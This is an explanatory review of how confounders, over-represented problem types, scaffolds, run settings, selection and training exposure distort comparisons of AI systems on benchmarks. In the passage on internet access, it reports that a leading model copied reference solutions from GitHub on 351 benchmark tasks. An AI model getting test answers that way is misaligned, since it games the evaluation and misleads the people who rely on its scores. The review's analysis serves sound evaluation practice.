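# Confounding and over-represented problem types in comparisons of AI systems

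## What a comparison of AI systems estimates and how it can mislead

Developers, researchers and regulators compare AI systems mainly by giving them the same test and ranking the scores. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a mark in a surface served as a reference point for measuring heights. Companies use benchmarks to market new models, and under the European Union's AI Act they help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks.

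An evaluator runs every system on every problem, or instance, in a benchmark. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, often 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The evaluator then averages each system's scores and ranks the systems from the highest average to the lowest. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) uses the example of two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. One solved 396 tasks (79.2%) and the other solved 394 (78.8%).

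Such a list shows only that one set-up solved two more of those 500 tasks than another did, though most people who see it conclude that the top entry is the better system. The gap may come from the systems, but it may also come from the software and settings of each run, what each system saw in training, luck, or a test in which one kind of problem appears many times.

### What a score averages over

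Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average in a general form:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every instance μ in M

Here π stands for the system, M for the set of instances and R(π, μ) for the result of system π on instance μ. E is the expected value, the average over many repeated runs, which is used because the same system can pass an instance on one run and fail it on another. The weight p(μ) is the probability of meeting instance μ, and the weights add up to 1.

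An ordinary leaderboard gives each of its n instances a weight of 1/n. This p comes from counting every instance once, and hardly anyone chooses it to describe the problems people actually have. Yet the ranking depends on p. Hernández-Orallo discusses an extreme case, the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats another on average over all possible problems when probability is spread across them in certain very even ways. Real problems do not follow such a spread, so one system can be better than another, but only relative to some p.

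Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores from an index that the research group Epoch AI builds out of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering benchmarks alone. A software company and a mathematics department could reasonably choose different models from these results. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on another general index, the opposite of Epoch AI's overall order. The mix of tests may not fully explain this reversal, because two organisations can also run the same model in different ways.

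Benchmark makers disagree about the target mix p, meaning the proportions of problem types about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose their fields by share of economic output or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark covers fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. Adding more instances to either kind of benchmark would not settle the disagreement.

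Doing well on one mix of problems is also little guarantee of doing well on another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that the group expects of its employees. Nearly equal scores can also hide differences between models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 test questions. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but models that close can still succeed on different questions, in which case a different p would separate them.

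The other symbols in the formula need the same care. Huang points out that a leaderboard for AI agents ranks whole configurations, each consisting of a model, its scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent and supplies its prompts, tools and limits), its stopping rule and its budget. To draw conclusions about the model alone, an evaluator would have to run several models in each scaffold and each model in several scaffolds. The scoring rule R can also affect the ranking. On one agent benchmark that Huang examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the grading, but GPT-4o ranked first when an AI judge did.

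*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines the value of a model as the average outcome if the full target population used it. This average outcome under assignment can differ from the average recorded for people who chose the model themselves. "A is better than B" has no definite meaning until someone states the systems, the run conditions and p.

### Splitting a gap into system and conditions

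Suppose system A runs under conditions a, and system B under conditions b. Write Y_A(a) for A's score under a, and likewise for the rest. Adding and subtracting B's score under a splits the gap in two:

Y_A(a) − Y_B(b) = [Y_A(a) − Y_B(a)] + [Y_B(a) − Y_B(b)]

The bracket Y_A(a) − Y_B(a) is the difference between the systems when both run under a. The bracket Y_B(a) − Y_B(b) is the confounding. It is the amount B would gain just from running under a instead of b, and the published gap includes it even though it has nothing to do with A.

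The difference in conditions can be large enough to reverse the order of the two systems. For example, if A scores 70 under a and B scores 66 under b, A leads by 4. If B would have scored 74 under a, that lead splits into 4 = (−4) + 8. B is better by 4 points under a, and the difference in conditions added 8 points to A's lead. But nobody observed Y_B(a), so getting a value for it requires another run or an assumption.

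A confounder is a variable that both differs between the systems being compared and affects the score, so its effect mixes with theirs. A time limit that affects scores but is the same for every system does not confound the comparison. Running the systems on different days of the week doesn't either, assuming the day has no effect on scores.

*Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation failures in machine learning by Liao, Taori and colleagues, describes a case from metric learning, which trains programs to judge how alike two items are. Newer methods seemed to improve steadily on older ones, but most of the apparent progress had come from better networks and more tuning. When researchers gave all the methods the same underlying network and the same tuning budget, the best ones differed marginally at most.

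A comparison from 2026 allows the split with real numbers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its score reflects how few actions a system needs compared with people. The figures that travelled after GPT-6 Astra's release were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out, acknowledging that TNW's own coverage had made the same pairing, that the two scores came from different scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, the one behind Sol's 7.8%. It reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Since Astra is the model with a score under both, it is easiest to let Astra change conditions instead of Sol:

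99.9 − 7.8 = [99.9 − 62.7] + [62.7 − 7.8] = 37.2 + 54.9

The models differ by about 55 of the 92 points under the standard scaffold. The other 37 come from the change in conditions, which includes both the adapter and a different setting for how much the model reasons.

Changing Sol's conditions instead could give a different split. If Sol scored 40% with the adapter, the systems would account for 59.9 points of the gap and the conditions for 32.2. If it scored 80%, the systems would account for only 19.9. There is some reason to expect Sol's score to rise, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes took Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. Those are different games, though, so that result can't be used directly to calculate the split here. Even if every score were known, there may be no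 single answer to how much of the gap came from the scaffold.

A comparison also depends on what counts as part of the system. Someone comparing models will treat the adapter as a test condition, while someone comparing products, each with the software its maker designed for it, will treat it as part of the system. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them. Either definition works if both sides of the comparison use it, but the pairing of 99.9% with 7.8% did not apply the same definition to both.

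### Noise, mediators, interactions and selection

Confounding is easy to confuse with four other things that affect a score. If a coach times two runners to find out which is faster, and one runs downhill while the other runs on flat ground, the slope is a confounder.

Each runner's time will also vary by a few seconds from day to day. This random variation, called noise, averages out over repeated runs or more independent instances. The effect of the slope does not, so even the average of a hundred downhill runs would overstate the runner's speed on flat ground. Noise alone is enough to leave many rankings undecided. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, and counted a pair as decided only if the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero and the gap was at least 2 percentage points. Thirty-nine failed that test. With a stricter interval that accounts for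 comparing all 45 pairs at once, none passed. Some of these pairs may be so close that even a longer test would find no difference worth acting on.

One runner may be faster than another because of a longer stride. Stride length is then a mediator, a variable through which the runner, or in this case the AI system, affects the result. Comparing the runners only at equal stride lengths would remove part of the difference the comparison is meant to measure. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote itself unusually precise and dense notes. If the notes helped, their quality is part of what makes Astra good at the games, and an evaluator should not adjust for it. A cap on note length should be the same for every system, however, because the evaluator sets it. Whether to hold a variable equal therefore depends on what determines its value, and a table of results rarely includes that information.

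Now let it rain, and let one runner have smooth soles. Rain slows both, but it slows that runner more. An interaction of this kind is a condition that helps or hurts one system more than another. In the notation above its size is

[Y_A(a) − Y_B(a)] − [Y_A(b) − Y_B(b)]

which is zero when a change of conditions moves both systems equally. It is also exactly the amount by which the two ways of splitting the ARC-AGI-3 gap would disagree. Interactions limit what equal treatment can achieve. Running everyone under identical conditions removes the confounding by those conditions, but the result still holds only for the conditions the evaluator chose, and another common set might favour someone else.

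Selection biases the comparison when the coach records one runner's best time out of five and the other's only time. The best of several results is better than a typical one even if the runner hasn't changed. A system that succeeds half the time on each attempt has a 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. On tau2-bench, another benchmark for agents, Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. This measure is legitimate for a user who can try four times and recognise the good answer, but comparing it with another system's single-attempt score is misleading.

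Less obvious forms of selection are common. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six adapter results at different reasoning settings. Their average is 98.3%, so choosing the best added only about 1.6 percentage points. Evaluators can also choose which problems to include. Hernández-Orallo notes that researchers who do this when testing their own method may report something close to its best-case performance as its average.

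### Clusters, and an early study of biased problem sets

A pupil who misunderstands a passage of text will lose marks on many of the exam questions about it, so twenty questions on one passage are not twenty separate tests of reading. Such a group is a cluster, a set of instances similar enough that a system's results on them tend to be correlated. Instances can be similar in ways other than topic. When Luo and colleagues mapped test questions by how models performed on them, neighbouring questions often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No".

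Instances in a cluster carry less information than the same number of independent instances, so the usual error bar is too narrow. A large cluster also has a large weight in the average and pulls it towards the systems' results on that type of problem. Either effect can occur without the other. Replacing every instance in a test with ten copies of itself leaves the average unchanged but shrinks a naive error bar, even though the copies add no information. Copying only the geometry questions can also change the average.

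Liao and colleagues separate internal validity, whether a comparison is sound on its own benchmark, from external validity, whether its result carries over to other problems. Confounding damages internal validity. An over-represented problem type is not a confounder, at least when both systems face the same instances, because both then get the same mix of problems. But a comparison on that mix can be internally valid and still give the wrong answer for the target mix.

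These worries predate language models. Howe and Dahlman's 2002 paper, *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, examined how researchers compared planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They assembled 2,057 problems and 13 versions of seven planners, and used experiments and earlier work to check eight assumptions behind such comparisons.

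Planning problems come in domains, such as stacking blocks or transporting packages, and each domain is a natural cluster. The number of problems per domain varied widely. A contest held in 2000 supplied 892 problems from five domains, while an older collection supplied 293 from fifty. Package transport, known in the field as logistics, was especially common. Two "mystery" domains in the 1998 contest were also logistics problems, under meaningless names. One of the planners in the study had been built with an emphasis on logistics.

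Howe and Dahlman first asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Of the nine planners they could check this way, eight did significantly better on problems from those domains than on the rest. Excluding timeouts, one of them solved 52 of 61 development problems and 234 of 889 others. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Howe and Dahlman acknowledge that the developers' lists were short and probably incomplete. The development problems may also have been easier for every planner, which would make difficulty a confounder in the study itself.

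Their second experiment avoids that problem. They drew a random set of domains, ranked the planners by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times. With 30 domains in each draw, about half of those available, 44 of the 78 pairs of planners (56%) kept the same order in all ten rankings. With five domains, only 21 pairs (27%) did. The planners were the same throughout, so the changes in order came from the choice of domains.

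Howe and Dahlman also found a clear interaction between the planner and the order of definitions inside a problem. Shuffling the definitions doesn't change the problem's content, yet the most sensitive planners solved some shuffled versions and failed others for about 40% of the problems, compared with 3 to 4% for the least sensitive. Moving to a machine with less than half the processor speed and half the memory barely changed how many problems each planner solved, though they caution that some planners were built for far more memory than either machine had.

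For claims about planning in general, Howe and Dahlman recommend choosing test problems at random from the benchmark domains. This guards against evaluators picking favourable problems, but it does much less to correct a collection with too many logistics problems, as they suspected theirs had, because a random sample will on average contain the same proportion of them.

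## Differences in how systems are run

The planners that Howe and Dahlman tested solved nearly as many problems on a slow computer as on a faster one. A language model's score depends on many choices besides the machine. The evaluator chooses the prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on time and length, the computing environment, the company that serves the model and the way answers are marked, as well as a scaffold if the system is an agent. Any of these choices can confound a comparison.

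### From the prompt to the marking

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. But in December 2025, Epoch AI compared four software packages for running it and found that each used different wording for the prompt. The default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, ranged from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. This result is only weak evidence that the settings don't matter. A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test would probably have missed a real effect of 2 or 3 points.

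Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent's score repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. An evaluator who runs each system once can easily mistake this noise for an effect of the run conditions.

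The prompt can greatly affect a model's measured score when a program has to read the answer. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, asked models to write each action in a fixed format, which a short pattern-matching rule extracted. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a sentence such as "We will use Translate" instead. The rule extracted nothing in 76.4% of its runs, and its measured accuracy was below 2%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt multiplied its measured accuracy by 26 but barely changed its accuracy on the outputs that the rule could read, so the original score mostly reflected the model's formatting.

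For agents, the scaffold usually matters more than the sampling settings. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o solved 66.7% of the tasks in its best scaffold and 40% in its worst, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on nine benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks in a scaffold designed for them and 34% in a general-purpose one.

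Scores differ between scaffolds partly because scaffolds differ in how often a run ends with an answer. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. For clinical calculations and for finding facts in long patient histories, they measured separately how often an agent answered and how well it did on the questions it answered in every scaffold. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, but scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type.

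Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they switched off the part that summarises old history, Qwen3.6-35B's history exceeded its limit in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and the model's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. When they removed the plan that the scaffold displayed at every turn, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on those tasks fell from 18% to about zero, but Qwen's did not change.

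Evaluators also revise their scaffolds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a major upgrade in February 2026 that changed the scaffold, the environments and the limits on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI re-ran key models, whose performance improved significantly, and dropped the older results from its default graph. Otherwise the graph would have compared models run under different conditions. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell from the improvement alone how much the scaffold contributed.

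The same time limit may affect one system more than another, and the rule for unfinished work can matter as much as the limit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 50 minutes for each of 642 software tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78, but the study graded whatever code it had written by then, and 65 of those attempts passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered Gemini's score from 94.9% to about 85%. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, now allows 8 hours per task. The strongest models rarely or never reach that limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the full test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and also reached its cap on output length.

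Memory and processor power can affect an agent's score because the agent installs software and runs tests while it works. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least resources, a statistically significant gap. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic's system treated each task's listed resources as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit. The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's remedy of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing a setting that doesn't affect the scores. The team also requires new runs whenever the resources change.

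Internet access can have a larger effect. While revising their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of these. The other 114 amount to about 16% of the 731 tasks in the benchmark at the time. By contrast, scores often change little when evaluators leave out a few tasks that won't run. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and calculates that doing so would lower GPT-5 Mini's official leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

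Many companies serve the same open-weight models, some less well than others. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers. It averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers. For its published scores, it normally reruns until the errors are gone. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Providers did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, so a comparison that ignores provider problems would be biased against new models.

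The way a program connects to the model can also affect benchmark scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that scores on τ-bench differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one.

Finally, results can depend on who or what marks the answers. Epoch AI warns that the choice of a second model as a judge or simulated user can have a sizeable effect, though it gives no figure. In Huang's example, replacing human experts with an AI judge changed which system came first. Faulty marking and faulty tasks may also lower every system's score without changing the order much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958.

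### Five confounds in one study

Mukherjee and colleagues came across their formatting problem while studying something else. They wanted to know whether an agent takes the same steps when it gets the same task in a different language. They ran eight models in 41 languages, about 2.4 million runs in all, and compared the sequences of tools that the models used. Their measure of similarity was

S = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

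where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two sequences and M is the number of steps that match in order. It is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for sequences with no tool in common. They use "confound" broadly, for any property of the measurement that moves the result by as much as the effect under study. The five that they list distort this similarity score, not the models' scores on the tasks.

The most basic problem is the lack of a baseline for how much a model's steps vary when it gets the same task twice in the same language. At a temperature of 0.5, the average similarity between such runs was only 0.63 to 0.80 for the four models in the main comparison. Anyone who assumed it was 1 would wrongly attribute this variation to the language. Replacing a baseline of older runs, which had a different token limit, with a properly matched one didn't reverse the result, but it made the estimated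 effect of language 38% larger.

The other four each reversed a ranking or the sign of an effect. Short sequences tend to score higher than long ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the translation tool, the sequences became shorter and similarity across languages seemed to rise. For Google's Gemma-3-27B the apparent gain was 0.023, but comparing sequences of similar length showed a loss of about 0.04. Empty sequences distort the scores even more, because two of them count as identical. As a result, GPT-OSS-120B, whose actions the rule could seldom parse, had the two highest raw similarity scores in the study.

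Inconsistency within one language also limits how large a gap between languages a model can show. Qwen3-235B had the largest gap of the four models at a temperature of 0.5 but the smallest at 0, and the rankings at the two temperatures had a correlation of −0.80. The ranking changed even though all four models ran at the same temperature each time. At temperature 0, dividing each model's similarity across languages by its similarity within one language gave results between 71% and 73%, so the models barely differed on this measure.

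The last confound is chance agreement. Because there were only five tools to choose from, tool sequences for unrelated tasks had an average similarity of about 0.56. Correcting for this changed which of two smaller models kept more of its behaviour across languages. These reversals involve few models, so they show that such errors can reverse a comparison, but not how often this happens.

### When reported scores agree

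Despite the many ways to distort a score, Epoch AI found that developers' reported results on GPQA-Diamond were close to its own. It compared scores for eight models, each from a different developer, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest difference in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Reported scores were 0.7 points higher on average, which noise could easily produce.

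This agreement is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark. Smaller ones could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single developer's score would have had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to stand out. The agreement is consistent with the modest effects of prompt and temperature that Epoch AI measured on the same questions. GPQA-Diamond needs no scaffold, however, so there is little reason to expect similar agreement for agents.

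### Whether the scaffold belongs to the system

Suppose that an evaluator runs systems A and B in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| B | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| Average | 63 | 70 | 66.5 |

B leads by 6 points in scaffold 1 and trails by 4 in scaffold 2. People only ever use a model with a scaffold, so asking which model is better apart from any scaffold may seem artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree that people use agents this way, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate what the model contributes, and that readers do treat leaderboards as rankings of models. As with the ARC-AGI-3 adapter, the answer depends on whether the comparison is of models or of products.

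To compare models, Epoch AI suggests running them all with the same standard scaffold, such as the minimal mini-SWE-agent. To find out what the strongest systems can do, it suggests using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

Running both models in a standard scaffold s measures the difference Y_A(s) − Y_B(s), which is what someone needs if they have already chosen s and are deciding which model to run in it. But this difference has opposite signs for the two scaffolds in the table, and there is no particular reason to treat either scaffold as neutral. Even a minimal scaffold has quirks that may suit some models better than others. Mini-SWE-agent, for instance, stops any command after 30 seconds by default. Zhang and colleagues also mention a scaffold that its developers had tuned around one model, in which another model scored lower.

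Using the best scaffold for each system gives the difference between their highest scores:

max Y_A(s) − max Y_B(s) = 72 − 68 = 4

This puts A ahead, and it is the right comparison for a buyer who can choose any scaffold. However, it makes effort a confounder. If A's developer tried twenty scaffolds and B's developer tried two, part of A's lead may come from the longer search. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also adds selection bias, and Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. An evaluator can reduce these problems by giving every developer the same tuning budget, and by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

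Many leaderboards mix the two approaches. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds, and the rest in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2% in mini-SWE-agent. They state that each entry is a combination of model, reasoning setting and scaffold, so the 6-point gap is a fair comparison of two combinations but not an estimate of the difference between the two models.

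### Running every system in every scaffold

The table above is a small crossed design, in which every system runs under every condition. This makes it possible to split each score into four parts:

score = overall average + system effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The overall average is 66.5. A averages 66, so its system effect is −0.5, and the effect of scaffold 1 is −3.5. Together these predict a score of 62.5 for A in scaffold 1. A actually scored 60, so the interaction term there is −2.5. The term is +2.5 for A in scaffold 2 and for B in scaffold 1, and −2.5 for B in scaffold 2. B leads by 6 points in scaffold 1 and trails by 4 in scaffold 2, so the full interaction is 10 points.

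If B's average lead is D and the interaction is I, B leads by D + I/2 in one scaffold and D − I/2 in the other. Here those leads are 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 − 5 = −4, so the order reverses. This happens whenever half the interaction is larger than the average lead, so a small interaction can reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

Scaffold 2 also raises the average score by 7 points. This doesn't affect the order of the systems if both use the same scaffold, but it does if they use different ones. A in scaffold 2 beats B in scaffold 1 by 6 points, while B in scaffold 2 beats A in scaffold 1 by 8. The published gap between the two systems could therefore be any of four values, depending on which scaffold each one used.

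B's average lead of 1 point comes from weighting both scaffolds equally. If 60% of the intended use is in scaffold 2, the average lead is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and above 60% A is ahead. A crossed design therefore still needs a target mix, but it lets readers apply their own.

Changing the scaffold can reverse which of two models does better. On the browser tasks of Wang and colleagues, Gemma4-26B succeeded 11% of the time in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while GPT-OSS-120B never did. In Claude Code, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26% of the time and Gemma4-26B 10%. There were only 24 tasks, each run three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

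### How much of the variation comes from the scaffold

Variance decomposition splits the variance in a grid of scores into shares for the systems, the scaffolds and their interaction. In the example, the sum of squares over the four cells is 1 for the system effect, 49 for the scaffold effect and 25 for the interaction term. Out of the total of 75, the systems account for about 1% of the variance, the scaffolds for 65% and the interaction for 33%.

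Three studies from 2026 did this with real agents and got very different results. The shares below leave out the variance due to tasks and repeated runs where the published figures report it separately.

| Study | Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models × 3 scaffolds, software tasks | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models × 5 scaffolds, medical tasks | 71% | 15% | 15% |
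| Dan and colleagues | 3 models × 3 scaffolds, software tasks | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each team tested. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and scaffolds that ranged from a deliberately bare one, which didn't retry after a tool failed, to one with extensive checking and recovery. That combination makes a large share for the scaffold more likely, and they don't claim that their result holds in general. Wang and colleagues used five existing scaffolds, mostly with their standard settings. In the study by Dan and colleagues, two of the three models solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for differences between scaffolds. The third, Inkling, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%, depending on the scaffold.

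The shares of variance also depend on whether the researchers analysed average scores or single results. Before adjustment, Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of the variance in average scores to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to repeated runs. Dan and colleagues analysed individual successes and failures, which depend mostly on the task and on luck, so the model accounted for only 2.7% of the variance and the scaffold for 0.3%. The two studies' scaffold figures are therefore not comparable.

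Random variation between runs can also look like an interaction between model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found six reversals in nine comparisons between pairs of models and pairs of scaffolds. But each score came from two runs of 100 tasks, and no two models differed by more than 5 points in the same scaffold. Given how much single runs varied in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, some of those reversals may be due to chance. The effect of the scaffold itself, 8.5 to 13 points for each model, is harder to explain by chance.

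A scaffold can worsen results on some safety tests even when its average effect is small, because improvements on other tests offset the losses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety test results and finds that the scaffold had little effect on average, while the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large.

### Hierarchical models and missing combinations

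Complete grids are expensive. Running the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs more than $47,000, even though each has only two or three scaffolds and many combinations are missing. Hierarchical models can make better use of such incomplete data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a method and free software for fitting these models to AI test results. A typical model adds effects for the system, the scaffold, the task and their interactions to predict the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success.

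Measuring accuracy in log-odds instead of percentage points can change the result near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 73% is nearly the same change in log-odds as a rise from 88% to 95%. Two systems that improved by these amounts would show an interaction of 16 percentage points but almost none in log-odds. A reversal like the one between A and B appears on both scales.

Hierarchical models also use partial pooling, which means that they treat the effects of different scaffolds, say, as draws from a common distribution and move uncertain estimates towards its centre. Suppose that true scaffold effects have a standard deviation of 4 points around zero, and that an evaluator measures one at +10 with a standard error of 4. The pooled estimate is

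10 × 4² / (4² + 4²) = 5

With a standard error of 1 it would be 9.4. So a lucky result on a few tasks counts for less than a well-measured one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach even for tests with fewer than 20 results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the data available.

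Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a hierarchical model to ask how well agent benchmarks rank the underlying models. They define reliability as the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models:

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_e/(n_T · n_S))

Here σ²_M is the variance of the lasting differences, σ²_MT is that of the interaction between model and task, σ²_MS is that of the interaction between model and scaffold, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The test has n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by n_T but doesn't change σ²_MS/n_S. If σ²_MS is as large as σ²_M and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks the test has. Four scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.8.

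On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models alone. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few scaffolds. For example, agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of models in Online-Mind2Web was estimated at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

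Hardy and colleagues caution that a hierarchical model still produces an answer when no data connect two parts of a leaderboard, but that the answer then depends on the model's starting assumptions. If A had run only in scaffold 1 and B only in scaffold 2, the evaluator would have just two scores, 60 and 68. B's 8-point lead could come from B, the scaffold, or both. A third system that ran in both scaffolds would provide a link. If it scored 7 points higher in scaffold 2, the evaluator could subtract 7 from B's score and estimate that B is 1 point better than A. That equals B's average lead in the full table, but it doesn't show that B leads by 6 in one scaffold and trails by 4 in the other.

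## Differences in what systems saw in training

Differences in training data can distort a comparison of two models as badly as a scaffold can. An evaluator can check a scaffold's effect by running both models again in a different one, but can't retrain a large model on other data to measure the effect of its training data.

A language model's training data can help it on a test by including the test instances themselves, close copies of them, or other instances of the same kind of task. Pupils can be helped in a maths exam in the same ways. One might have seen the paper the night before, another might have worked through the same problems with the names and wording changed, and a third might have seen none of the problems but spent a month on past papers and learned how the exam was laid out.

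*DVD* (2026) presents a method for detecting close copies, or variants, of test instances. It defines a variant of an instance x as v = τ(x), where the transformation τ may change the wording, syntax or story but not the core content f(x). A model trained on v can answer x as if it had seen x before.

Exposure means that a system saw test questions, or close copies of them, during training. This is a leak because it reveals the solutions to those questions, so a correct answer no longer shows that the system could have worked it out. Practising the same kind of task isn't a leak, because it doesn't reveal those solutions. But if one system had more exposure or more practice than the other, either difference confounds a comparison of their underlying ability, meaning what they could do with equal preparation.

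### Giving every model the same practice

In the 2010s, a benchmark usually came with its own training set, and researchers trained every model on that same set before testing. Developers of today's language models choose their own training data and often don't publish it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed restoring equal practice among the systems being compared. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, some developers add question-and-answer material to the text a model first learns from, and others choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

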